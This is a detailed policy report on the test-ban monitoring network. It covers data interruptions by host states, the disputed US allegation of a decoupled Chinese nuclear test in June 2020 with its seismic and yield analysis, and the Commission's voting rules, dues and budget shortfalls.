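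Despite the silence, one seismic and three infrasound stations recorded the explosion. Russia's weather service later listed four isotopes found in Severodvinsk: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. These are products of nuclear fission, whereas Russian officials had spoken only of an "isotope power source". Pollack notes that the list confirmed fission but revealed little else.

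More complete measurements might have shown what kind of reactor it was. Few foreign stations could have supplied them, because by 18 August the simulated plume had reached only one station outside Russia, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. Russia may therefore have protected the missile's design while drawing far more attention to the accident. Pollack suggests that officials may also have wanted to avoid alarm at home.

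Russia could have made a better argument than Ryabkov did. A reactor accident is not a nuclear test, and Article IV lets states protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the Treaty. But if that clause let a host cut off data whenever its stations might detect a military secret, the duty to supply data would mean little. Daryl Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, said that hiding the missile's technical details was "not a legitimate reason" to stop transmissions.

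Events so far have been more consistent with Russia's later promise to keep its stations running. Two of the stations that stopped transmitting data in 2019, Bilibino and Peleduy, were among those being renovated in 2025.

### China and the charge of blocking data

China started sending data from its stations on 1 January 2014, after Zerbo visited the country and the Secretariat trained Chinese station managers. In the Commission's announcement, Zerbo urged other countries with "unresolved issues" over stations to follow China's lead (Scoop, 2014). The radionuclide station at Lanzhou became the first in China to be certified, in December 2016, and four more followed (CTBTO, *Four more IMS stations certified in China*, 2017). Two of those four are primary seismic stations, which send their data to Vienna through a separate network at the national data centre in Beijing.

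In 2018 all five certified stations in China stopped transmitting. The US State Department raised this in its April 2020 annual report on compliance with arms control agreements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* quotes the accusation that China was "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations". The State Department also listed concerns about digging and other activity at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless (Tate 2020).

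The Commission gave a more ordinary explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. The data had stopped after testing and certification because the two sides were still negotiating the contracts for running the stations. All five stations resumed sending data when the negotiations ended in August 2019, with virtually no interruption since September 2019. The accusation appeared about eight months after the data resumed.

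Both accounts can be partly true. The stations had sent data for years before certification, so the equipment evidently worked without the new contracts. Someone in China either chose to stop sending data during the talks or had no money to continue. Stopping would have given China some leverage over the terms, but it could also have been an institute's refusal to work unpaid. The Commission had reason to describe the gap gently because it needed the stations back.

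The United States did not treat the gap as a breach of law. CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020) explains that the State Department separated breaches of legal obligations from concerns on which it could not reach a finding, and that most of the department's points about Chinese testing were concerns. The next year's report dropped the charge about data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

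The charge has nevertheless persisted. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish research institute PISM, mentions it in connection with the alleged test of 22 June 2020. The gap in transmission cannot have hidden that event, because transmission had resumed ten months earlier.

China has since made slow progress. The infrasound station at Kunming (IS16) was certified in 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Floyd presented the certificate in China that October, and he and a Chinese official launched the certification of two auxiliary seismic stations. All four of China's auxiliary stations are complete but uncertified, as are three others worldwide. A second infrasound station is under construction in Beijing. The Secretariat also sent teams to two Chinese radionuclide stations in 2025 and made an urgent purchase for one of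 them, which suggests that the government is not determined to keep outsiders away from its equipment.

### Iran's disputed silence

In the early 2000s a spokeswoman for the Commission said Iran's station had stopped sending data. The Irish Times' *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing* reports that Iran's representative in Vienna, Pirouz Hosseini, called this "erroneous" and said Iran had always supplied data. The station, which had begun operating in December 2001, was apparently the primary seismic station near the village of Charan, northwest of Tehran.

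The data centre's records should have shown whether any data had arrived. But Hosseini could have been sincere if the station was still sending data and the fault was on the link. Neither side seems to have published evidence, and it is unclear when normal transmission resumed. The Commission said that, in the meantime, stations in neighbouring countries could detect any seismic activity from a nuclear test.

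Iranian officials have also objected to the stations themselves. When the Commission announced a new seismic station in Turkmenistan, near the Iranian border, the diplomat Abolfazl Zohrehvand called such facilities "dens of espionage". According to RFE/RL, he suggested that Iran had halted plans to build more on its own territory. The Commission's spokeswoman replied that negotiators had chosen the sites in the mid-1990s, with Iran taking part. She added that a site's distance from an explosion can matter less than how well its rock carries seismic waves.

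Accusations of spying exaggerate what a seismometer can reveal, but they can still make hosting a station a political liability. Financial Tribune's *Iran's Nuclear Activities Not Being Monitored by CTBTO* says Iran later rejected an Al-Monitor report that the stations gave American policymakers a live view of its nuclear activity. Officials risk very little by delaying a new station, but they could be accused of helping foreign spies if they allow it.

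### What protects the network from its hosts

Overlapping coverage from other stations is the main protection when a seismic station stops sending data. When two earthquakes of about magnitude 4 struck Iran on 5 October 2024, the data centre analysed recordings from more than 25 stations, according to the CTBTO (2024). Losing one Iranian station would have made little difference.

Coverage is thinner for very small explosions, whose signals may reach only the nearest stations, and for radionuclides, which depend on the wind to reach a station. A host that stops its own stations from sending data can therefore gain most when the event is small or the evidence is radioactive gas and dust. This makes the 2019 interruption in Russian data more worrying than the Iranian one.

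A host might also send false data. To guard against this, equipment at the station adds a digital signature, a code computed from the data and a secret key. The data centre checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the data since the equipment signed them.

A valid signature does not prove that the sensor was measuring normally. Someone with access to the site could in principle disturb a seismometer or restrict the air entering a sampler, and the equipment would still sign the misleading result. The Secretariat makes this harder by having seismic and infrasound stations calibrated every year. Analysts can also compare a station's recordings with those of its neighbours.

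Hosts cannot easily hide gaps in the data. The Protocol requires the data centre to monitor stations and communications links continuously, and to alert those responsible when performance falls below the agreed level. The Secretariat already tracks how much data each part of the network delivers, and its logs show when a station stopped and whether the missing data arrived later. A host can delay data, but the signatures prevent it from altering them undetected once the station has signed them.

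States can also use instruments outside the network. The Treaty allows for "cooperating national facilities", and a state seeking clarification or considering an inspection could ask the data centre to use their data. Governments also have their own satellites and sensors, and can build more. By December 2023 Canada and Kazakhstan had a radionuclide station operating at Kurchatov, near the former Soviet test site, under a bilateral project (CTBTO, 2025). Canada then supplied enough helium to run it for a year, so the station still depends on foreign deliveries.

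### Breakdown or political decision

Stations fail often enough for ordinary reasons that a host could pass off a deliberate interruption as a fault. In 2024 the hydroacoustic stations delivered about 85 percent of their data, the particle detectors at radionuclide stations nearly 96 percent and the gas-sampling systems 87 percent. The missing particle data is equivalent to roughly three of the 70 or so certified particle stations sending nothing at any time. Some faults last a long time, such as one on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, where the Secretariat needed a ship to repair an underwater cable and scheduled the work for 2026.

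Analysts in Vienna cannot tell from the missing data alone whether a cable broke or an official cut the connection, so they have to look at the circumstances. Five Russian stations falling silent within days is suspicious when the normal level worldwide is about three. An outage that begins as a plume arrives is also suspicious, as is an explanation that changes. Requests for spare parts, technicians' visits and prompt delivery of stored data suggest an ordinary fault, although a government could arrange all of these after a deliberate interruption.

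The Secretariat's public statements are of limited help in explaining why a station has stopped sending data. The Secretariat depends on the host state to restore the data, so it has good reason to thank the operators and avoid discussing motives. Zerbo's praise for the Russian operators in 2019 was sensible diplomacy, and it left other governments to decide for themselves why the stations had stopped.

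## Detecting an event and judging it: the dispute over 22 June 2020

The monitoring network can record a tremor that nobody can explain. Even when governments agree on what caused a tremor, they can disagree about whether it broke the ban. The Secretariat records tremors and helps to identify their source, and governments decide whether anyone violated the Treaty. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the Treaty's Protocol also leaves governments the final judgment on what kind of event took place, and that it makes no provision for calculating an explosion's yield.

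North Korea announced its tests, so nobody had to argue over whether an event had been detected or how to judge it. The signals from 22 June 2020 were tiny, and the accused government denied having tested.

### The American accusation

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests. He said China had hidden them by decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He dated one test to 22 June 2020 but gave no time, magnitude or yield for it. He mentioned yields "in the hundreds of tons" only for tests that he said China was preparing.

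Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but had not concluded that China broke the ban.

Floyd answered the same day that the network could detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. He said it had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

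On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, presented evidence at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports his claim that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's test site. Yeaw put the time at 9:18 UTC and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23, a primary seismic station in the Commission's network, so China, as a signatory, could also see the data Washington was relying on.

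The CTBTO (2026) published a second statement from Floyd that day. He said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, and he gave coordinates for both. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said it was not possible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

China denied the accusation. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. China's ambassador repeated this to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion" at the same meeting, which sounded less certain than his remarks six days earlier.

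### Whether the Secretariat contradicted itself

Floyd's two statements can both be true. On 6 February he was responding to reports of a test with a yield in the hundreds of tonnes at an unknown time of day, and on 17 February to a question about a single minute. Analysts who had searched the whole day for a nuclear test would have had little reason to mention two tremors this small.

The data centre's own bulletin supports this explanation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found that the Reviewed Event Bulletin listed only one event that day in a wide area around Lop Nur, a magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38 UTC. It did not include the signals at 9:18. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete for this region only above about magnitude 4, so it omits many smaller events.

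The first statement was still worded too strongly. If nobody can tell what caused the two events, a small or decoupled nuclear explosion remains possible, and it is hard to say that the network recorded nothing "consistent with" a test. The first statement also gave 500 tonnes as the level at which the network could detect a nuclear explosion. In the second, Floyd changed "detect" to "identify", which is more accurate because the network had evidently detected something far smaller.

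Floyd's first statement misled careful readers. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers and Bermudez from the think tank CSIS, quoted it to support its finding of no seismic event at the site. Osugi, of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, found it unclear why Floyd had first reported nothing and then two events. He suggested that Washington and the Secretariat might have been in contact, since Yeaw's speech and Floyd's second statement came on the same day.

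Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the network registers "extremely small events" but cannot, with today's technology, determine the origin of everything it records.

### What outside seismologists found

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, looked for the signal and found one from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. Its analysts compared the signal's compressional and shear seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and produces mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces strong shear waves. The signal's compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as expected from an explosion.

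NORSAR neither confirmed nor refuted the allegation, and it could not locate the event precisely. Liang quotes its warning that natural earthquakes "can produce similar patterns", particularly when analysts have only one good station. A fault sends out different mixtures of waves in different directions, and a single station records only the mixture that reaches it. NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that the event could still have been natural.

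Seismologists can do much better with a larger event. On 27 February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 tremor struck close to the test site, producing waves about 100 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings of it from several stations in central Asia with older ones, and found that the new recordings looked more like those of the region's earthquakes than those of China's nuclear tests.

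Steven Gibbons has also examined the recording that the United States released for June 2020. In a post reproduced in *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, he noted another signal from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one the Americans had marked. He had reached no conclusion at that point. His observation fits the Secretariat's pair of events better than it fits Yeaw's description of "a singular explosion".

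Analysts disagree about what the pair means. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a Berlin research institute, treats it as support for the American case, because an explosion in a cavity can produce one signal and the cavity's collapse a second. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) mentions the same possibility but notes that ordinary earthquakes can also come in close pairs. The Secretariat's coordinates put the two points about 60 kilometres apart, which counts against the collapse theory, though less strongly than it seems to, because the locations could be wrong by tens of kilometres.

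Sources also disagree about where the event occurred. SWP places it beneath the test site, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that both of the Secretariat's locations are more than 100 kilometres from the site. If those locations are roughly right, the American account is probably wrong, but nobody has published the error margins needed to judge how reliable they are.

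### Satellite images and a search for missed events

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant activity or change but called their findings inconclusive. The images are weak evidence against a test because they show only two moments, the site is large, and a small explosion deep in a tunnel might leave no mark on the surface.

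They also searched public earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event, about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 pm local time. That is 10:38 UTC, so the event was almost certainly the tremor in the data centre's bulletin. It struck 80 minutes after the disputed signals and has no obvious connection with them.

Kitov instead used waveform cross-correlation. Two events in nearly the same place produce similar recordings at the same station, so a computer can use the recording of a known event as a template and search for similar signals, even ones that barely rise above the background noise. Kitov writes that this can lower the detection threshold about tenfold.

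He used 76 templates to search the network's data from 21 to 23 June and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours and in places with a history of such events, which suggests that mining and other industry caused them. No analyst had reviewed these automatic results.

The study does not settle the dispute, because Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test and did not specifically examine the signals at 9:18. His templates came from the data centre's bulletins for 2003 onward, so none was a recording of a known Chinese nuclear test. The method works best when the template event and the hidden event are close together, so an explosion in a new spot might match none of the 76 templates.

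Comparing new signals with recordings of old tests could make detection more sensitive. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who wrote that this might let the network detect underground explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. But a match would show only that something had happened near an old test, and analysts would still need to work out whether it was nuclear.

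None of the public evidence shows that the event was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced the shaking. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material. The United States may have other evidence, such as intercepted conversations or air samples, but Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it did. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the accusation seriously, in part because secret intelligence may support it and because China has been expanding the site. Other governments can reasonably share his suspicion, but they cannot check any intelligence that the United States has not shown them.

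### How large an explosion magnitude 2.75 implies

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield with formulas fitted to tests of known size. A standard one, which the seismologist John Murphy derived for Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For magnitude 2.75, the logarithm of the yield in kilotons is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes of TNT. This assumes a fully coupled explosion, one packed tightly against the surrounding rock. If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, the real yield would have been about 380 tonnes.

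An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is plausible for a weak signal at one station, would put the fully coupled yield anywhere between about 2 and 14 tonnes. The formula may also not hold for so small an explosion. It agrees well with China's known underground tests, which had yields of about 1 to 650 kilotons and magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5, according to a study led by Waldhauser, but 5 tonnes is roughly 200 times smaller than the smallest of those tests. Published estimates of the fully coupled yield vary accordingly. Osugi cites a NORSAR range of 3 to 15 tonnes, SWP gives an American estimate of 10 tonnes, and Dando told Brumfiel it was perhaps tens of tons.

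The decoupling factor is the most uncertain number. Liang takes the factor of 70 from a 2012 US National Academies report, which describes it as the strongest effect on record, from a test in a salt dome. The report gives an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for hard rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that achieved factors of 5 to 10. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock. A salt lake may not have the thick salt layers that a large cavity needs, so the factors for rock are the safer assumption.

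The table multiplies four estimates of the fully coupled yield by these factors. All figures are in tonnes of TNT.

| Type of cavity | Factor | NORSAR, low end | Formula | US estimate | NORSAR, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully coupled) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Long, tunnel-like | 5–10 | 15–30 | 27–54 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
| Hard rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 108–216 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
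| Salt dome | 70 | 210 | 378 | 700 | 1,050 |

The same tremor could therefore come from a 3-tonne chemical blast or a nuclear explosion of about a kiloton. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. But SWP is assuming that China muffled the explosion in a cavity (decoupling), which is part of what the United States has to prove. A few tonnes of ordinary explosive without a cavity, or a small earthquake, could produce the same signal.

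### What the 500-tonne threshold means

Floyd's 500-tonne threshold for the network makes sense only for fully coupled explosions. By Murphy's formula, one of that size would have a magnitude of about 4.2, close to the level at which Kitov considers the regional bulletin complete. The signals of June 2020 had an apparent yield of 5 tonnes, about a hundredth of the threshold, and their waves were about 30 times smaller than those of a 500-tonne explosion. Comparing 380 tonnes with the threshold would therefore wrongly suggest that the alleged test was only just too small to identify.

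A decoupled explosion can therefore exceed 500 tonnes and still escape identification. With a decoupling factor of 70, a 500-tonne test would look like a 7-tonne one and register at about magnitude 2.8. Floyd's first statement therefore could not rule out a decoupled test in the hundreds of tonnes, as the reports had alleged.

Hiding a test this way is difficult, however. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing more than 30,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. In hard rock, radioactive gas can also escape through cracks and reveal the test. The Soviet Union did hide one decoupled test from foreign seismologists, but it used a salt cavity at Azgir, in western Kazakhstan.

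### Whether the ban covers the smallest explosions

If China set off a nuclear explosion with a yield of hundreds of tonnes, it broke the test ban under any interpretation. The exact definition of a banned explosion matters for much smaller experiments. United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of "very-low-yield" tests. DiNanno also accused Russia of supercritical tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself and grows.

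SWP explains that the Treaty sets no minimum yield because the negotiators wanted to avoid a loophole. Liang writes that the negotiators all shared the "zero-yield" reading, under which any self-sustaining chain reaction breaks the ban. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that states never agreed on a definition. They add that the zero-yield line is in practice more political than technical, because it is hard to say exactly where a self-sustaining reaction begins.

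Both can be right, since governments can share an understanding without writing it into the text. The missing definition would matter if China admitted to tiny nuclear explosions and argued that the Treaty allowed them. China has instead said that it has always kept to its moratorium and has "never" acted against the Treaty, so its dispute with Washington is mainly about what happened at Lop Nur.

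A zero-yield ban is almost impossible to verify from a distance. A hydronuclear experiment, which goes just past the point of a self-sustaining reaction, may release less nuclear energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off, and a seismometer cannot separate the two. Such experiments have limited military value. According to Liang's account of the National Academies report, they would help mainly with safety tests, some problems in computer codes and certain simple designs. Larger tests, between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, could help a state develop better implosion weapons.

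Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree on a definition. If the United States insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would accept an agreement allowing monitored tests below a limit of perhaps 500 tons. Such a limit would permit the tests that the National Academies considered useful for new designs. It would also be hard to enforce, since a government could use decoupling to make a larger test look like a permitted one. Lawyers, Guns & Money suggests a narrower exception for safety tests, but other states would have to guess what the experimenters were really trying to learn.

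### What the missing procedures could have done

The Treaty's other verification procedures cannot be used until the Treaty enters into force. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the negotiators had intended these procedures for events below the network's detection limits, down to what he called "zero plus".

Clarification might have helped most at the start. The United States could have asked about the two signals at 9:18 on 22 June 2020, and China would have had to answer within 48 hours. China might have replied only that it knew of no explosion, or it could have named a quarry or supplied recordings. So far it has rejected the charge in general terms, and SWP complains that it has offered no convincing alternative explanation. If the tremors were small earthquakes, however, China might have little to offer beyond its seismic data.

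Osugi suggests that China could have prevented the suspicion by announcing chemical explosions in advance. But the Treaty encourages states to do this only for explosions of 300 tonnes or more. A chemical blast that matched the signals would have been far smaller, so China would have had no reason to announce it.

An inspection in the summer of 2020 could have looked for radioactive gases. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and argon-37 one of 35 days, so inspectors would have had weeks, or at most a few months, to detect them. They would also have needed to know where to search, because an inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across, too small to include both of the Secretariat's points, let alone the test site as well. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event. To use an inspection well, it would have had to act within days on a signal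 from one station and persuade 30 members of the Executive Council to vote for one.

An inspection now would find none of those gases. Inspectors could still look for a cavity or damaged rock by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending seismic waves into the ground. Finding a cavity would strengthen the American case without proving it, since China could have dug one for a permitted chemical experiment. Proof would probably require drilling for long-lived radioactive debris. Inspectors would then have to show that the debris came from 2020 and not from one of China's tests there before 1997. If China had used a sealed steel vessel, the surrounding rock might contain little debris.

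Existing recordings may be better evidence. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that "surely" recorded the event. Stations on several sides of Lop Nur could fix the location and depth and show whether the waves spread evenly, as they do from an explosion. A depth of many kilometres would practically rule out a test. China could release these recordings without any treaty in force, although sceptics would want independent stations to confirm them. Yeaw said that China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

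### Confidential talks and an experiment in Nevada

In September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump at the White House, the Wall Street Journal reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing the accusation in private (summarised in Williams 2026, *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*). In talks on the margins of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, the Americans pressed China to respond to the charge of secret testing. China again denied it, according to Говорит Москва's Russian summary of the report, *WSJ*. The two sides planned another round in October and were discussing ways to reduce risks and verify each other's conduct, but were not drafting an arms control agreement.

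On 30 September, NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to study decoupling. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that the experiment took place in a tunnel, used radioactive tracers, and concerned the kind of decoupled explosion that Washington accuses China of using. The results should help analysts refine their models and could narrow the range of decoupling factors in the table, though rock in Nevada may behave differently from rock at Lop Nur. Even with better models, the evidence from 2020 would still come from only one station.

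A week later CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, including American national laboratories. China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). This was a change of approach, since China and Russia had declined an invitation from the Biden administration to observe work at the Nevada site, according to SWP. The Chinese news site Guancha adds that officials had talked about visits to test sites, but that the discussions were informal and at an early stage. Neither government seems to have announced a visit by early December 2026.

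## Authority without a treaty in force: dues, votes and usefulness

An international body can have three kinds of authority. It has factual authority if governments believe its reports, even those that hurt their own case. It has coercive authority if it can make governments obey or penalise them for refusing. It has political weight if governments consider its views before they act, although nothing forces them to. The Commission, much like a weather service, has plenty of factual authority and no coercive authority. It also has some political weight, mostly among governments that already support the Treaty.

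### Belief, compulsion and political weight

The network's factual authority is easiest to see when a government relies on it in a dispute. In February 2026, the US State Department based its case against China on a recording from one of the Commission's stations. The network had also demonstrated this authority in 2006, when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test. Hoell (2019), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in danger*, puts the test's yield at about 0.7 kilotons, below the one kiloton that the network's designers had aimed to detect.

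Governments believe the network less readily when it records nothing. Hoell points out that American accusations of small Russian tests also cast doubt on the network, because it had detected no such tests. The lack of a signal will not persuade a government that thinks Russia tests below the detection limit. This disadvantages an innocent state under suspicion, since the absence of a signal may be the best evidence it has.

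The Commission has almost no coercive authority. It can stop paying a station operator who has not done the work, and a member that falls a year behind on its dues loses its vote. The 1996 resolution gives no other ground for taking a vote away, so a member that set off a nuclear weapon would keep its vote if it had kept up with its dues.

The Commission's political weight is harder to measure. Inter Press Service's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 168 to 1, with 3 abstentions, for a resolution calling for the Treaty's entry into force. The United States cast the only vote against. The vote reflects support for the Treaty more than for the staff in Vienna. Hoell's account of a 2019 meeting to prepare the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the staff have lower standing,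 since the Commission's representatives were seated among the non-governmental groups at the back of the room.

Floyd's warnings do get attention. In April 2026 he told reporters at the United Nations that a test by the United States, Russia or anyone else would lead others to follow, in a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped", according to Lederer (2026), in *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*. Neither country has tested since then, but the Soviet Union had stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the Commission existed.

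### How the members decide

Under the founding resolution, as published by the CTBTO, members should decide everything by consensus. If they cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps looking for agreement. After that, procedural questions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and substantive questions need a two-thirds majority. If members disagree about which kind of question they face, it counts as substantive unless two-thirds decide otherwise, so a narrow majority cannot pass a budget by calling it procedural.

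No member has a veto, unlike in the Conference on Disarmament. If all 188 members voted, 126 could adopt a budget over the combined objections of the United States, China and Russia. But they have good reason not to, because a majority cannot make the outvoted members pay their share or keep their stations running. The large contributors and station hosts therefore have far more influence over the budget than their single votes give them.

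The rule about unpaid dues can matter more than the size of the required majority. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (2020), more than 70 states were behind on their dues in July 2020, unusually many, partly because of the pandemic. The members were about to choose an Executive Secretary, and Lassina Zerbo wanted a third term. A candidate would have needed 123 votes if all 184 members of the Commission had been able to vote, but only 76 if 70 of them had lost their votes.

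The resolution allows an exception for a debtor whose failure to pay "is due to conditions beyond the control of the member". The members could not agree on who qualified, and in October 2020 they voted on rival proposals. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) calls the vote controversial and links it to the tension over Zerbo's candidacy. A rule meant to collect money had become a way to influence who could vote in the election, which Floyd won the following year.

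### Who pays, and the shortfall of 2025

Members pay according to the United Nations scale of assessment, adjusted because some UN members have not signed the Treaty. The scale is based mainly on national income. The United States pays the most, 22.47 percent in 2019 according to Hoell. The Commission bills its members partly in dollars and partly in euros to limit its losses when exchange rates move. The table uses figures from the CTBTO's annual report, and its last column assumes that the members' bills add up to the whole budget.

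| Part of the budget | 2025 budget | 2024 dues collected by year's end | 2025 dues collected by year's end | Unpaid for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $81.5 million | 95.4% | 84.3% | $12.8 million |
| Euros | €57.8 million | 93.4% | 83.5% | €9.5 million |

Counting one euro as one dollar, as the Commission does for budgeting, the 2025 budget was $139.3 million and the shortfall was about $22.3 million, or 16 percent. At actual exchange rates the shortfall was somewhat larger in dollars, because a euro was worth more than a dollar. If members had paid at the previous year's collection rates, the shortfall would have been only about $7.6 million on the Commission's one-to-one basis.

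By the end of the year, 104 of the 187 members had paid in full. The annual report does not name the other 83. Their number is a poor guide to the amount unpaid, because the UN scale has a floor of 0.001 percent, and a state at that floor owes the Commission about $1,400 a year. Dozens of such states could default without forcing the Commission to cancel a contract.

The unpaid share rose by 10 to 11 percentage points in a year. Only the United States and China have assessments large enough for either to have caused that rise alone. Otherwise, several middle-sized contributors must have fallen behind at the same time. The United States cannot have withheld its whole payment for 2025, since that would have left at least 22 percent unpaid. A late or incomplete payment by either the United States or China would fit the figures.

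If late payment was the cause, the payments were more than a few weeks late. In May 2026 the European Union noted only a "slight improvement" in collection since the end of December, and asked the Secretariat for contingency plans in case the dues stayed unpaid (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session*, 2026).

The members also froze the budget. Mayhew and Höfter explain that the budget traditionally follows "zero real growth", rising only with prices. For 2026 and 2027 the members chose zero nominal growth, so the total for 2026 is the same $139.3 million as for 2025. If prices rise by 3 percent, the Commission loses about $4 million a year in purchasing power. A Philippine account, *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025), credits the country's ambassador, who chaired the working group on the budget, with the diplomacy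 behind the budget's approval in November 2025.

The members still had to approve an update for 2027. In May 2026 the working group asked the Secretariat for a new version, and in June the European Union said it hoped for consensus "at an early date" (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session*, 2026). The Secretariat produced its revision in July. At the end of August the EU supported the revision but said it was concerned about the freeze, and urged all signatories "without exception" to pay what they owed (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session*, 2026). The Commission's next session is scheduled for 25 to 27 November (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Raimonds Oškalns chairs first CTBTO Preparatory Commission meeting in 2026*, 2026).

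The freeze limits what the Secretariat may plan, but the Secretariat can adjust in advance. Arrears are harder to plan for, because they reduce the cash for work that members have already approved, and the Secretariat may not know until late in the year how much will be missing.

### American money and its conditions

American governments have used the dues to show what they like and dislike about the Commission. For fiscal year 2005, the United States paid $19 million towards a budget of $105 million. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Cuts CTBTO Funding* reports that Congress then approved the Bush administration's request to cut nearly $5 million from the next year's payment, after the House defeated a Senate attempt to restore the money. Hoell adds that the administration refused to pay for work on inspections.

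The United States fell far enough behind on its dues to lose its vote, The Washington Times (2007) reported. Most of the political appointees responsible seemed untroubled. They pointed out that the United States, as a signatory, would keep receiving data from the stations whatever it owed. They were right about the rules, since the resolution takes away only a debtor's vote. A government that wants the seismic data but doesn't care about its vote therefore loses little by falling behind.

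Congress later wrote a similar preference into law. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes bills from Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton that would stop all American funding except money for the International Monitoring System. The two had first tried this after the UN Security Council backed the test ban in September 2016. The Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* reports that the limit became section 1279E of the annual defence act passed in November 2017, and suggests that it might not materially change the total available for the network. The Secretariat can spend American dues on stations and use other members' dues for whatever Congress will not fund.

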